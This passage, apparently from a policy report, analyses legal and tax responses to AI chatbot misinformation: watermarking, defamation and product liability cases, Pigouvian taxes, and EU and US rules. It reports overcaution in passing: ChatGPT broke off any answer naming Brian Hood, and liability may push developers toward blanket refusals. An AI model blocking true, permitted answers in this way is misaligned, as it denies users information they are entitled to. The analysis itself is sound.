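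A provenance record is information attached to a file that says which tool made it. A digital signature can make the record hard to forge, but a missing record does not show how the file was made. A screenshot of an image usually lacks the record, as does chatbot text copied into a web page. *Culling Misinformation from Gen AI* (Khatiwada, Donaher and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a traceable fingerprint of the model and prompt into the output itself, but does not test whether the fingerprint would survive editing.

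A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours one half. A human writer would pick favoured words about 50 percent of the time. If the model picks them 70 percent of the time, a 200-word passage will contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100. A human writer would use that many by chance in fewer than one in 10 million passages.

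If an editor replaces three-quarters of the words, the number of favoured words falls to about 110, and roughly one human passage in 11 would contain at least that many. Short claims are also hard to trace. A 20-word sentence from the model would contain about 14 favoured words, and about one human sentence in 17 would contain at least 14. Only someone with the key can run the test, so an investigator needs the developer's help.

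Statistical detection uses a model's usual style to identify its text and needs no cooperation from the developer. Telling one company's model from another's is harder than separating AI text from human text, which already requires careful correction for errors. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 90 percent of the articles that firm A's model wrote, but also attributes 5 percent of other articles to that model. If the model wrote 100 of 1,000 articles, the detector would correctly identify 90 and wrongly add 45, so a third of its attributions to firm A would be wrong.

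That is poor evidence about any single article, but it may be good enough for calculating market shares. The detector attributed 13.5 percent of the articles to firm A, and the correction used for AI text in general recovers the true share:

(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

The correction works only if the error rates are right, so the court would need fresh tests whenever a company released a new model.

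### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer then has no logs of what the model writes, and users can remove the software that adds provenance records or watermarks. A developer can try to train a watermark into the model itself, but further training may weaken it. Statistical detection remains possible, though further training can also change the model's style.

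Suppose firm A's chatbot produced 42 percent of the false articles behind a $10 million harm, firm B's produced 28 percent, and unidentified users of open-weight models produced the other 30 percent. If A and B pay only their own shares, the public recovers $7 million. If they also have to cover the remaining $3 million in proportion to their shares, A's bill rises from $4.2 million to $6 million and B's from $2.8 million to $4 million. Companies would then pay partly because investigators could trace their output, which would discourage them from keeping good records.

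A court could instead follow *Summers* and make every developer liable unless it showed that its model did not cause the harm. That would reward record-keeping, but the developer of an open-weight model could almost never clear itself. Basing its share of damages on downloads would be arbitrary, because one copy may sit unused while another is used to generate a million articles. Heavy liability could also stop companies from releasing models that researchers can inspect and small organisations can afford to run.

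Under *ConAgra*, losing control of a product is not a complete defence. It would still be fairer to judge the developer of an open-weight model by what it did before release, such as whether it tested for dangerous medical errors and promoted the model for medical advice. Evidence of that conduct exists even if nobody can trace any article. The people who run the model and publish its output would be responsible for what they do with it, if investigators can find them.

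## Claims under consumer protection, product liability and defamation law

Developers already face consumer protection, product liability and defamation suits, which do not depend on a public right or on dividing responsibility for a harm across a whole industry. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general-purpose law of this kind can deal with AI without new statutes, and that hurried legislation tends to favour the largest companies. This argument is strongest when the harm falls on someone in particular. The table shows how far the main claims also cover harms to the public at large.

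| Claim | Who sues | What the plaintiff must show | What a court can award | Misinformation it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Usually a state | The company misled people about its product | A penalty for each violation, and orders to change practices | Errors the company's marketing concealed |
| Defamation | The person or company described | A false and damaging statement about the plaintiff reached someone else, and the defendant was at fault | Compensation, and in some countries an order to stop | Falsehoods about identifiable people and companies |
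| Product liability | The injured person | A defective product caused an injury or damaged property | Compensation for that injury or damage | Errors that lead to physical harm |

### How a jury counted 75,000 violations

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act prohibits businesses from knowingly making false or misleading statements in connection with a sale if the statements tend to deceive people. The state does not have to show that any particular customer lost money. The act also prohibits unconscionable practices, which take grossly unfair advantage of people's inexperience. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each willful violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children* (2026).

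In the jury phase of New Mexico's case against Meta, in March 2026, jurors considered specific statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg and two other executives, AP reports. The state contrasted the company's public assurances with its internal research, according to Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*. Meta replied that it disclosed the risks and had not lied about its intentions. The jury found 37,500 willful violations of each of the two provisions:

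37,500 × 2 × $5,000 = $375 million

The state had wanted to count all 208,700 of Meta's average monthly teenage users, for a penalty of about $2.1 billion. A juror, Linda Payton, told AP that the jury compromised on the number of teenagers affected but chose the maximum penalty because each child was worth it. The jury therefore counted violations by the number of teenagers affected rather than the number of false statements, and counted each teenager once under each provision.

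It is not clear how the jury settled on 37,500. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) describes the figure as a quarter of the state's teenagers. That would mean New Mexico has about 150,000 teenagers, fewer than the number of teenage users the state wanted to count. Some people may have had more than one account.

The choice of unit affects the calculation more than anything else. Suppose a developer runs 20 misleading advertisements for a chatbot in one state. The advertisements reach 400,000 residents, and 100,000 of them subscribe.

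| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement | 20 | $100,000 |
| A subscriber | 100,000 | $500 million |
| A resident who saw an advertisement | 400,000 | $2 billion |

If each subscriber lost 40 cents' worth of time to the chatbot's errors, together they lost $40,000. The penalty could be 2.5 times or 50,000 times that loss. In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. That amount implies at least five million violations, more than two for every resident of the state, so the judge cannot have counted just one violation per resident.

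A penalty of this kind can deter a company without requiring proof of millions of small losses. But the state does not have to use the money to repair any of the harm.

### What a claim about advertised accuracy would have to show

A consumer protection claim over advertising also avoids the main defences that protect a chatbot's answers. The advertisement is the company's own speech, so Section 230 does not cover it, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

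The state would first need a claim specific enough to test. Suppose a developer advertises that its assistant answers health questions with 99 percent accuracy. Independent graders check a random sample of 2,000 real answers and find 100 wrong. That error rate of 5 percent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, is roughly five times what the advertisement implied. The state would also have to show that accuracy matters to customers, which should be easy for health advice, and that a reasonable customer would have believed the claim despite any disclaimer. To collect penalties for willful violations, it would need evidence of what the company knew, such as internal tests showing the 5 percent rate.

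Regulators have already pursued companies over claims about their AI tools' accuracy. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state said the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figures it advertises. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which claimed its tool for detecting AI text was 98 percent accurate. Independent tests on general-purpose text had found it right 53 percent of the time.

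Large developers usually promise less. After losing a case in Munich in May 2026, Google said it works to ensure "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information", as Connor reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. An assistant that is wrong 5 percent of the time fits that description. A court might dismiss vaguer praise, such as "reliable", as ordinary sales talk.

A state could still use a company's courtroom arguments against its marketing. In an Illinois defamation case, Google argued that because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). A company that argues this in court will find it awkward to advertise the same summaries as a source of facts. But it can consistently say that its product is usually right and sometimes wrong, and a clear warning saying so would help it against both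 defamation and consumer protection claims.

The larger weakness is that these laws regulate a company's claims about its chatbot, not the chatbot's answers. The developer in the example could comply by deleting "99 percent" from its advertisements and leaving the error rate at 5 percent. Customers would then know to check more answers, which would take perhaps another minute each. An order like the one the FTC issued to Workado does some good because it requires the company to have evidence for any accuracy claims it makes, so a developer under such an order would have to measure its chatbot's accuracy before advertising it.

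### Chatbots and false accusations

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), a Delaware judge, lists five elements of defamation. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the plaintiff, have a defamatory meaning that the third party would understand, and cause injury. The plaintiff must also show fault, which for a private person usually means negligence. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that knowledge, which is an awkward test when no employee chose the words.

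The main cases have reached different stages.

| Case | What the AI system allegedly said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A radio host had been accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | An activist had taken part in the Capitol riot | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company | A federal judge returned it to state court in January 2026 |
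| *Starbuck v. Google* | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | A judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | A judge let most of it proceed in September 2026 |

Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The journalist, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that this was false. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Walters lost on three grounds. First, a reader with the journalist's experience of ChatGPT, who had seen its warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact. Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI fell short of a reasonable publisher's standard of care. The judge rejected the argument that it is negligent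 to release a model knowing it will make mistakes, because that would make a developer liable however careful it was. Third, Walters conceded that the answer had caused no actual damage.

Wolf River Electric has a stronger case because it appears to be a private company and can identify lost business. It alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The January ruling only decided which court will hear the case.

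Robby Starbuck's first suit, against Meta, was settled without a ruling, and he then advised Meta on bias in its AI. His second, against Google, concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025. He says that he had complained publicly since 2023, and that Google's legal department received two written notices before any of the 22 appeared. Adams held that those notices could help to prove that Google knew about the falsehoods. Starbuck also alleges that output from Google's AI stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge had to accept that this was possible at such an early stage, but an assessor should not accept a chatbot's count of its own audience in place of the company's logs.

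James Keene's case matters because it concerns search summaries, which people see without choosing to consult a chatbot. Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement, and Google argued that readers could have followed the link and checked. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim to Go Forward* (2026), the judge answered that many ordinary users would have no reason to do so. The judge also distinguished *Walters*, because someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts, not for AI-written work.

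A Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google and held the company liable for false AI Overviews about publishers. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each breach of the court's order. Google has said it will appeal.

### Falsehoods about nobody in particular

All these plaintiffs could sue because the false statements were about them. A chatbot that says a vaccine causes infertility defames nobody. The manufacturer might have a related claim for product disparagement, but it would recover its own lost sales, not the cost of an outbreak. False statements about history are even harder to sue over. Under American law the dead cannot be defamed, so nobody has a claim when a chatbot misdescribes a nineteenth-century massacre.

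Suppose 4 percent of the 1.5 million false answers a day in the earlier example concern a living person or an existing company, and a quarter of those would damage a reputation. Defamation law would then cover 15,000 false answers a day, or 1 percent of the total. Most of these would never lead to a lawsuit, because the people or companies they describe would not find out about them.

Defamation law deliberately requires that a statement refer to the plaintiff, which stops people from suing over opinions and theories they dislike. Without this requirement, courts would have to decide disputes about science and history whenever someone felt strongly enough to sue.

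### When a wrong answer injures someone

Product liability law covers subjects such as medicine that defamation law leaves out, but only if someone is hurt. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must show that a defect in the product, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, caused physical injury or damage to other property. Lost time or money alone usually does not count. In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed claims that a gambling company's product was addictive, holding that New York law requires a physical injury, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026).

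Some people suffer physical injuries after following a chatbot's advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate answers led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

The medicine example shows how few people could bring such a claim. Of the 33,000 people who read an AI answer and stopped taking a drug, 3,000 stopped because of the answer. If one in 20 of the 33,000 needed hospital treatment, that would be 1,650 people, 150 of them harmed by the answer. A plaintiff usually has to prove that the defect more likely than not caused the injury, but on the statistics alone, there is only a 9 percent chance that the answer harmed any given one of the 1,650. A patient with a saved conversation and a doctor's testimony might do better. The other 2,850 people who stopped because of the answer but didn't need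 hospital treatment would probably have no claim.

A plaintiff must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims to proceed in May 2025. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, reads the decision as holding that the app may count as a product, while Arnold & Porter describe the question as still open when the case settled. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims arising from defects in the app, not from the ideas and expressions in it. That distinction is a serious problem for misinformation claims, because a wrong drug dose looks more like an idea in the app than a fault in its design. Similar reasoning protected the publisher of the mushroom guide.

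A plaintiff could answer that the defect is the lack of a safeguard, such as a check against approved drug labels. Arnold & Porter, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, expects design claims to depend on evidence that a safer alternative was feasible. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle part of the dispute by classifying certain AI systems as products and allowing claims against both developers and deployers.

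In *Garcia*, Conway also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component of the Character.AI app. If other courts agree, a developer whose defective model runs inside another company's product could be liable even though the other company sold the finished product.

### The European Union's two directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old rules, though a substantial update can bring a product under the new ones. A company that makes a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the final product, so model developers can be liable under the directive. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

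The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for any professional purpose. It does not cover purely financial loss. A court can help injured people prove their claims by ordering a company to disclose evidence, and by presuming a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

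It is less clear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice considered a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

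A developer will cite that case, and a patient will reply that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas a chatbot is software that produces it. The patient's argument seems better, since software that regularly produces dangerous dosage advice is less safe than people are entitled to expect. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new directive.

The European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law. The directive would have made some individual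 cases easier to win, but each claimant would still have needed a loss that national law recognises, so it would not have helped 50 million people who had each lost a minute.

### More accurate models or more cautious ones?

No published study appears to have measured whether these lawsuits reduce errors in general. Developers' incentives suggest that defamation suits mostly encourage caution about named people. Suppose defamation claims cost a developer $3 million a year. A filter that blocks doubtful statements about named people costs $500,000 and prevents 80 percent of those claims, leaving the developer $1.9 million better off. A system that checks every answer against its sources costs $5 million and halves errors on all subjects. It would save only $1.5 million in claims, leaving the developer $3.5 million worse off, even if it spared the public $10 million of diffuse harm.

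There is some evidence of this kind of caution. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write his name. This prevented the false accusation but also true statements about him and anyone else named Brian Hood.

Complaints may not even fix errors about the person who complains. Keene says Google apologised to him three times in 2025 for false summaries, one of which described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. His amended complaint alleges that the same statement appeared again in June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

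Defamation suits could improve accuracy more widely if courts focused on how the errors arose. Keene and Wolf River both allege that Google cited sources that did not support its statements. A developer that fixed this by checking every summary against its sources would also correct errors about medicines and history. But after *Walters*, developers have the easier option of adding warnings, which helped OpenAI win that case. According to Eric Goldman's blog, there is little point in bringing these cases if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability.

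Product liability is more likely to improve answers for everyone, because a safeguard that would have protected one patient usually protects others who ask the same question. It could also lead a developer to make its chatbot refuse all medical questions. Researchers could test which effect is larger by asking a chatbot the same questions about named people, medicines and history before and after a major ruling, and counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

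## Taxes, levies and regulatory duties

Governments can act on AI misinformation without waiting for a lawsuit. They can tax it, charge AI companies a levy and spend the money on repairing the harm, or require the companies to measure and reduce the risk.

### Charging for one more false answer

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. If a factory's next tonne of smoke would do $30 of damage to its neighbours, the tax is $30 a tonne. The owner will remove every tonne that costs less than $30 to remove and pay the tax on the rest. To set the tax, the government needs to know how much damage the smoke does, but not the best way to reduce it.

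The assistant in the earlier example gives 30 million factual answers a day and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Out of every million answers, 50,000 are false, and 400 of those lead someone to act harmfully. Suppose each of the 400 costs $100 on average, in medical care, wasted purchases and so on:

400 consequential false answers × $100 = $40,000 of harm per million answers

Nobody can tell in advance which false answers will do harm, so the tax has to apply to all 50,000, at 80 cents each. The company would owe $1.2 million a day.

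Cutting the error rate by one percentage point removes 300,000 false answers a day and saves the company $240,000 in tax. Suppose it costs the company $100,000 a day to get from 5 percent to 4 percent, another $200,000 to reach 3 percent, and another $400,000 to reach 2 percent. The company will stop at 3 percent, which is also the best result for society, because the next step would cost $400,000 to prevent $240,000 of harm. It will still pay $720,000 a day in tax on the remaining errors, so it has a reason to adopt any cheaper fix it finds later.

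A tax of 4 cents on every answer, true or false, would raise the same $1.2 million at the start, but the company would not reduce its tax by becoming more accurate.

### How far the rate can move

The 80-cent estimate depends on figures that nobody knows well. The table uses the earlier ranges for how often people read, believe and act on a false answer, and adds a range for the cost of each harmful case.

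| Assumptions | Harmful cases per 1,000 false answers | Cost of each case | Tax per false answer | Tax per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | $20 | 1.8 cents | $900 |
| Middle | 8 | $100 | 80 cents | $40,000 |
| High | 31.5 | $500 | $15.75 | $787,500 |

The highest rate is 875 times the lowest. At 1.8 cents, the company would save only $5,400 a day for each percentage point it cut from its error rate, so it would make none of the three improvements. At $15.75, it would make all three and still expect to pay about 32 cents in tax on each answer. If an answer earned less than that, the company would do better to refuse the question, even though it would have answered correctly 98 percent of the time.

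Separate rates for medicine, elections and other subjects would be fairer than a single one, but each would need its own estimate of harm.

### Choosing a target instead of a price

Kazemi and Mihalcea (2023), in *Misinformation as Information Pollution*, propose a Pigouvian tax on social media companies, but not on model developers. They don't expect anyone to calculate the rate that matches the damage. Climate economists have had the same problem with carbon, and some choose a tax that will meet an emissions target instead. Kazemi and Mihalcea want governments to set a similar target for reducing misinformation.

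With the costs in the example, a regulator who wanted the error rate to fall to 3 percent could start the tax at 30 cents and raise it each year. The error rate would not change until the tax passed 33 cents, and it would reach the target once the tax passed 67 cents. The regulator would not need to know how much harm a false answer does, but someone would still have to explain why the target was 3 percent and not 2 or 4, and a good explanation would depend on that harm. The method is most useful where a legislature can agree that there are too many errors but not on how much harm each one does.

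Kazemi and Mihalcea would tax only viral misinformation, meaning claims that pass some threshold of engagement, because fact-checkers already track those. This wouldn't work for chatbots, which can give a million people differently worded false answers. Each answer is seen by only one person, so none would count as viral.

Their case that the harm is large enough to tax is also weak. It relies partly on CHEQ's $78 billion total, which combines quantities that shouldn't be added together.

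### Who would certify that an answer is false?

Kazemi and Mihalcea do not define misinformation themselves and expect each society to do so democratically. They consider a tax gentler than a ban because each company could choose how to respond, for example by charging abusive users or giving up advertising. But officials would have to declare a claim false before they could tax it, which carries the same danger of political abuse as a ban.

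American courts would probably also object to a tax on false AI answers. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down a sales tax that applied to general magazines but not to religious, professional, trade or sports journals. Officials had to examine what a magazine had published to decide whether it owed the tax. A tax on false answers would require them to judge whether the content was true as well.

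One way to limit the problem is to tax only errors that nobody defends, though this would miss much of the harm. Independent graders could check a random sample of real answers, and the company could appeal their grades. If 5 percent of a sample of 2,000 answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about 20 percent of the tax bill. With a sample of 20,000, it would be about 6 percent.

### Taxing something easier to count

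A government could avoid judging what is true by taxing a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and roughly related to the harm. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) survey the options, including taxes on tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), payments for access to a model, computing time, the electricity that data centres use, and profits. They count misinformation among the costs that AI companies impose on others but consider it difficult to price.

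None of these proxies would reward accuracy. A tax on tokens might reduce it, because a developer could save money by training its model to leave out caveats and sources. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of very large models, including misinformation. They acknowledge that such a tax doesn't distinguish good uses of a model from bad ones. It would raise money from the companies that gain most, but it wouldn't give them a reason to fix errors.

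A discount for good performance could restore some of that incentive. Suppose a levy takes 1 percent of revenue, and the government halves it for any company whose error rate in an independent test is below 3 percent. A company with revenue of $10 billion and an error rate of 3.2 percent could save $50 million a year with a small improvement. A company at 8 percent might not try, and one at 2.9 percent would have no reason to improve further. A sliding scale would solve that problem, but companies may still learn to pass the test without improving much elsewhere, which is what worries Faivre and Cen. Someone would also have to certify falsehood again, though only for a list of test questions and not for everything the model writes.

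Taxes have practical advantages over newer kinds of regulation. Tax agencies already know how to collect and audit them, and the US Congress can pass a tax by simple majority through a special budget procedure, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The main practical risk is that the activity moves somewhere the tax doesn't reach. For example, if a tax made people switch from an assistant to an untaxed search engine that misled them more often, they would be worse informed.

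Faivre and Cen think a tax is unsuitable for some harms because a price implies that a company may cause as much harm as it can pay for. Their examples are privacy loss and discrimination, but the argument also applies to wrong polling dates, since few people would accept that a company may misdirect voters if it pays 80 cents each time.

### A levy for fact-checking and news

Under a flat levy, companies pay according to their size, and the money funds repairs. Faivre and Cen give two precedents from tobacco. Tobacco companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of their products, and in 2016 California raised its tobacco taxes and put some of the money into prevention lessons in schools. A levy of a tenth of a cent per answer on the assistant in the example would raise about $11 million a year, enough to employ 110 fact-checkers or local reporters at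 $100,000 each.

A levy is a better remedy for the loss of original reporting than any tax on false answers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect more accurate chatbots to take more readers from newspapers. If they are right, taxing errors could make that loss worse, while a levy could pay for some of the missing articles.

But a flat levy per answer does not make anyone more careful. At a tenth of a cent, the two firms compared earlier would pay $30,000 a day for A's 30 million answers and $20,000 for B's 20 million, even though B gives more than twice as many false answers.

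Although the government would no longer have to decide which answers are false, it would have to choose which newsrooms get the money, and it could deny funding to those that criticise it. A fixed formula, such as a payment for each reporter who covers local councils, would leave less room for favouritism than a grants committee that ministers appoint.

The levy could also face a free-speech challenge. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers, although nobody had shown that the state meant to censor them. If courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, a levy on three or four AI companies would resemble that tax. A general tax on digital services would be legally safer.

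### Three problems and three remedies

Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, argue that no single tool can be enough, because the market for information fails in three ways. Producers of low-quality content don't pay for the harm it does, a dominant platform promotes whatever holds attention, and readers check too little of what they read because much of the benefit of checking goes to other people.

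Zhang and Zhang match each failure with a remedy. A Pigouvian tax on low-quality content would cover both its direct harm and the damage it does to trust. Rules requiring provenance records would make checking easier. A fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, would make the platform give some weight to the public's welfare as well as its own profit. Zhang and Zhang prove that the right combination would produce the best possible outcome in their model if nothing changes over time.

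Since technology does change, they propose adjusting the tax according to an index of information pollution:

new tax = old tax + η × (index − target) / target

Here η sets how strongly the tax responds. If η is 10 cents and the index is 20 percent above its target, the tax rises by 2 cents.

The evidence for the combination comes from theory and a small simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers. Zhang and Zhang chose its settings rather than estimating them from data. The table gives some of the results, with pollution measured as the share of attention that goes to low-quality content.

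| Policy | Welfare | Pollution | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.05 | 0.774 | 0.312 |
| Tax | 78.68 | 0.663 | 0.323 |
| Subsidy for checking | 79.29 | 0.612 | 0.236 |
| Joint policy | 79.82 | 0.753 | 0.272 |

Zhang and Zhang emphasise that the joint policy produced the highest welfare, 2.3 percent above the starting point. But it hardly reduced pollution, and it lowered trust. On these figures, a legislator who wanted a cleaner information environment would prefer the tax alone. The simulated tax differs from the one in the theory because it raises the platform's cut of producers' revenue, which penalises good content along with bad.

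The theory assumes that the government can already tell high-quality content from low-quality content, so it does not address how to certify that content is false. Its most useful point is that a tax on producers does not change the incentives of the platform or the readers. The simulation is too far from real data to help set a tax rate.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

When a government imposes a regulatory duty instead of a tax, it tells a company what to do and does not have to put a price on the harm. The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, according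 to Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce the systemic risks of ChatGPT, including risks to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the company must also pay for independent audits, publish a register of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The Act requires OpenAI to find out whether false answers endanger public health or an election and to reduce any such danger, but it does not make false answers illegal.

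The Act also lists media pluralism among the things large services can put at risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. Researchers at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch are using their right to data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Those sites have little to gain from suing, since competing for readers is not in itself a legal wrong.

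It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but ChatGPT answers many people without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, the Act could cover a wrong drug dose only if ChatGPT searched the web before giving it.

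These duties have not yet started for ChatGPT, so there is no enforcement record for chatbots of this kind. The maximum fine is 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising register and obstacles to researchers. The Commission could prove all of these without deciding whether any post was false. It will be harder to prove that a company has done too little about a risk to public debate.

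### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made. The duty began on 2 August 2026, when Euronews published *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.

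There is almost no enforcement record here either. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a Polish office that opened on 28 October as the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations and impose fines. The EU is still drafting common technical standards for the marks, so companies have to comply before they know exactly what will satisfy a regulator.

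Marking AI text does little about misinformation directly, because a true article and a false one get the same mark. It could help an assessor count AI text without relying on error-prone detectors, as long as the marks survive editing. It would help less in dividing the cost among developers, because the Act requires a mark showing that AI made the text, but not one that names the company.

The Act's duties for the most capable models address the problem more directly. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act set these duties to start in August 2025 and allowed the Commission to fine developers from August 2026.

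Systemic risks include foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole, so mass medical misinformation could qualify. But the code of practice that many leading developers have signed singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. An assistant's unintentional errors about medicines don't clearly fit any of them. A developer could follow the code and give little attention to ordinary errors.

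### US state laws and the push to override them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. In California, the largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

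These laws were not written for diffuse harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If wrong answers about medicines injured 3,000 patients one at a time, there would be no single incident to report. A separate California law requires hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, but not in text.

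Even these laws may not last. Three proposals in Congress would replace or limit state rules.

| Proposal | What it would require of developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June 2026 | Large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks | Bars laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with more for larger developers | Sets uniform national standards |
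| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

Of the federal AI proposals, only the Senate draft looks able to cover misinformation, because its duty of care (a duty to take reasonable precautions) can apply to ordinary harms as well as catastrophes. Whether it would do so depends on how Congress defines those harms. The proposals are described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

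The Trump administration has also opposed state AI laws. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A month earlier the administration had singled out Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

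If Congress blocks state laws written for AI, general laws such as those on public nuisance and consumer protection could become more important. These laws don't target the development of AI models, so a state could argue that the House draft would not block them. A developer would reply that a court order to change a model has the same effect as a law about models.

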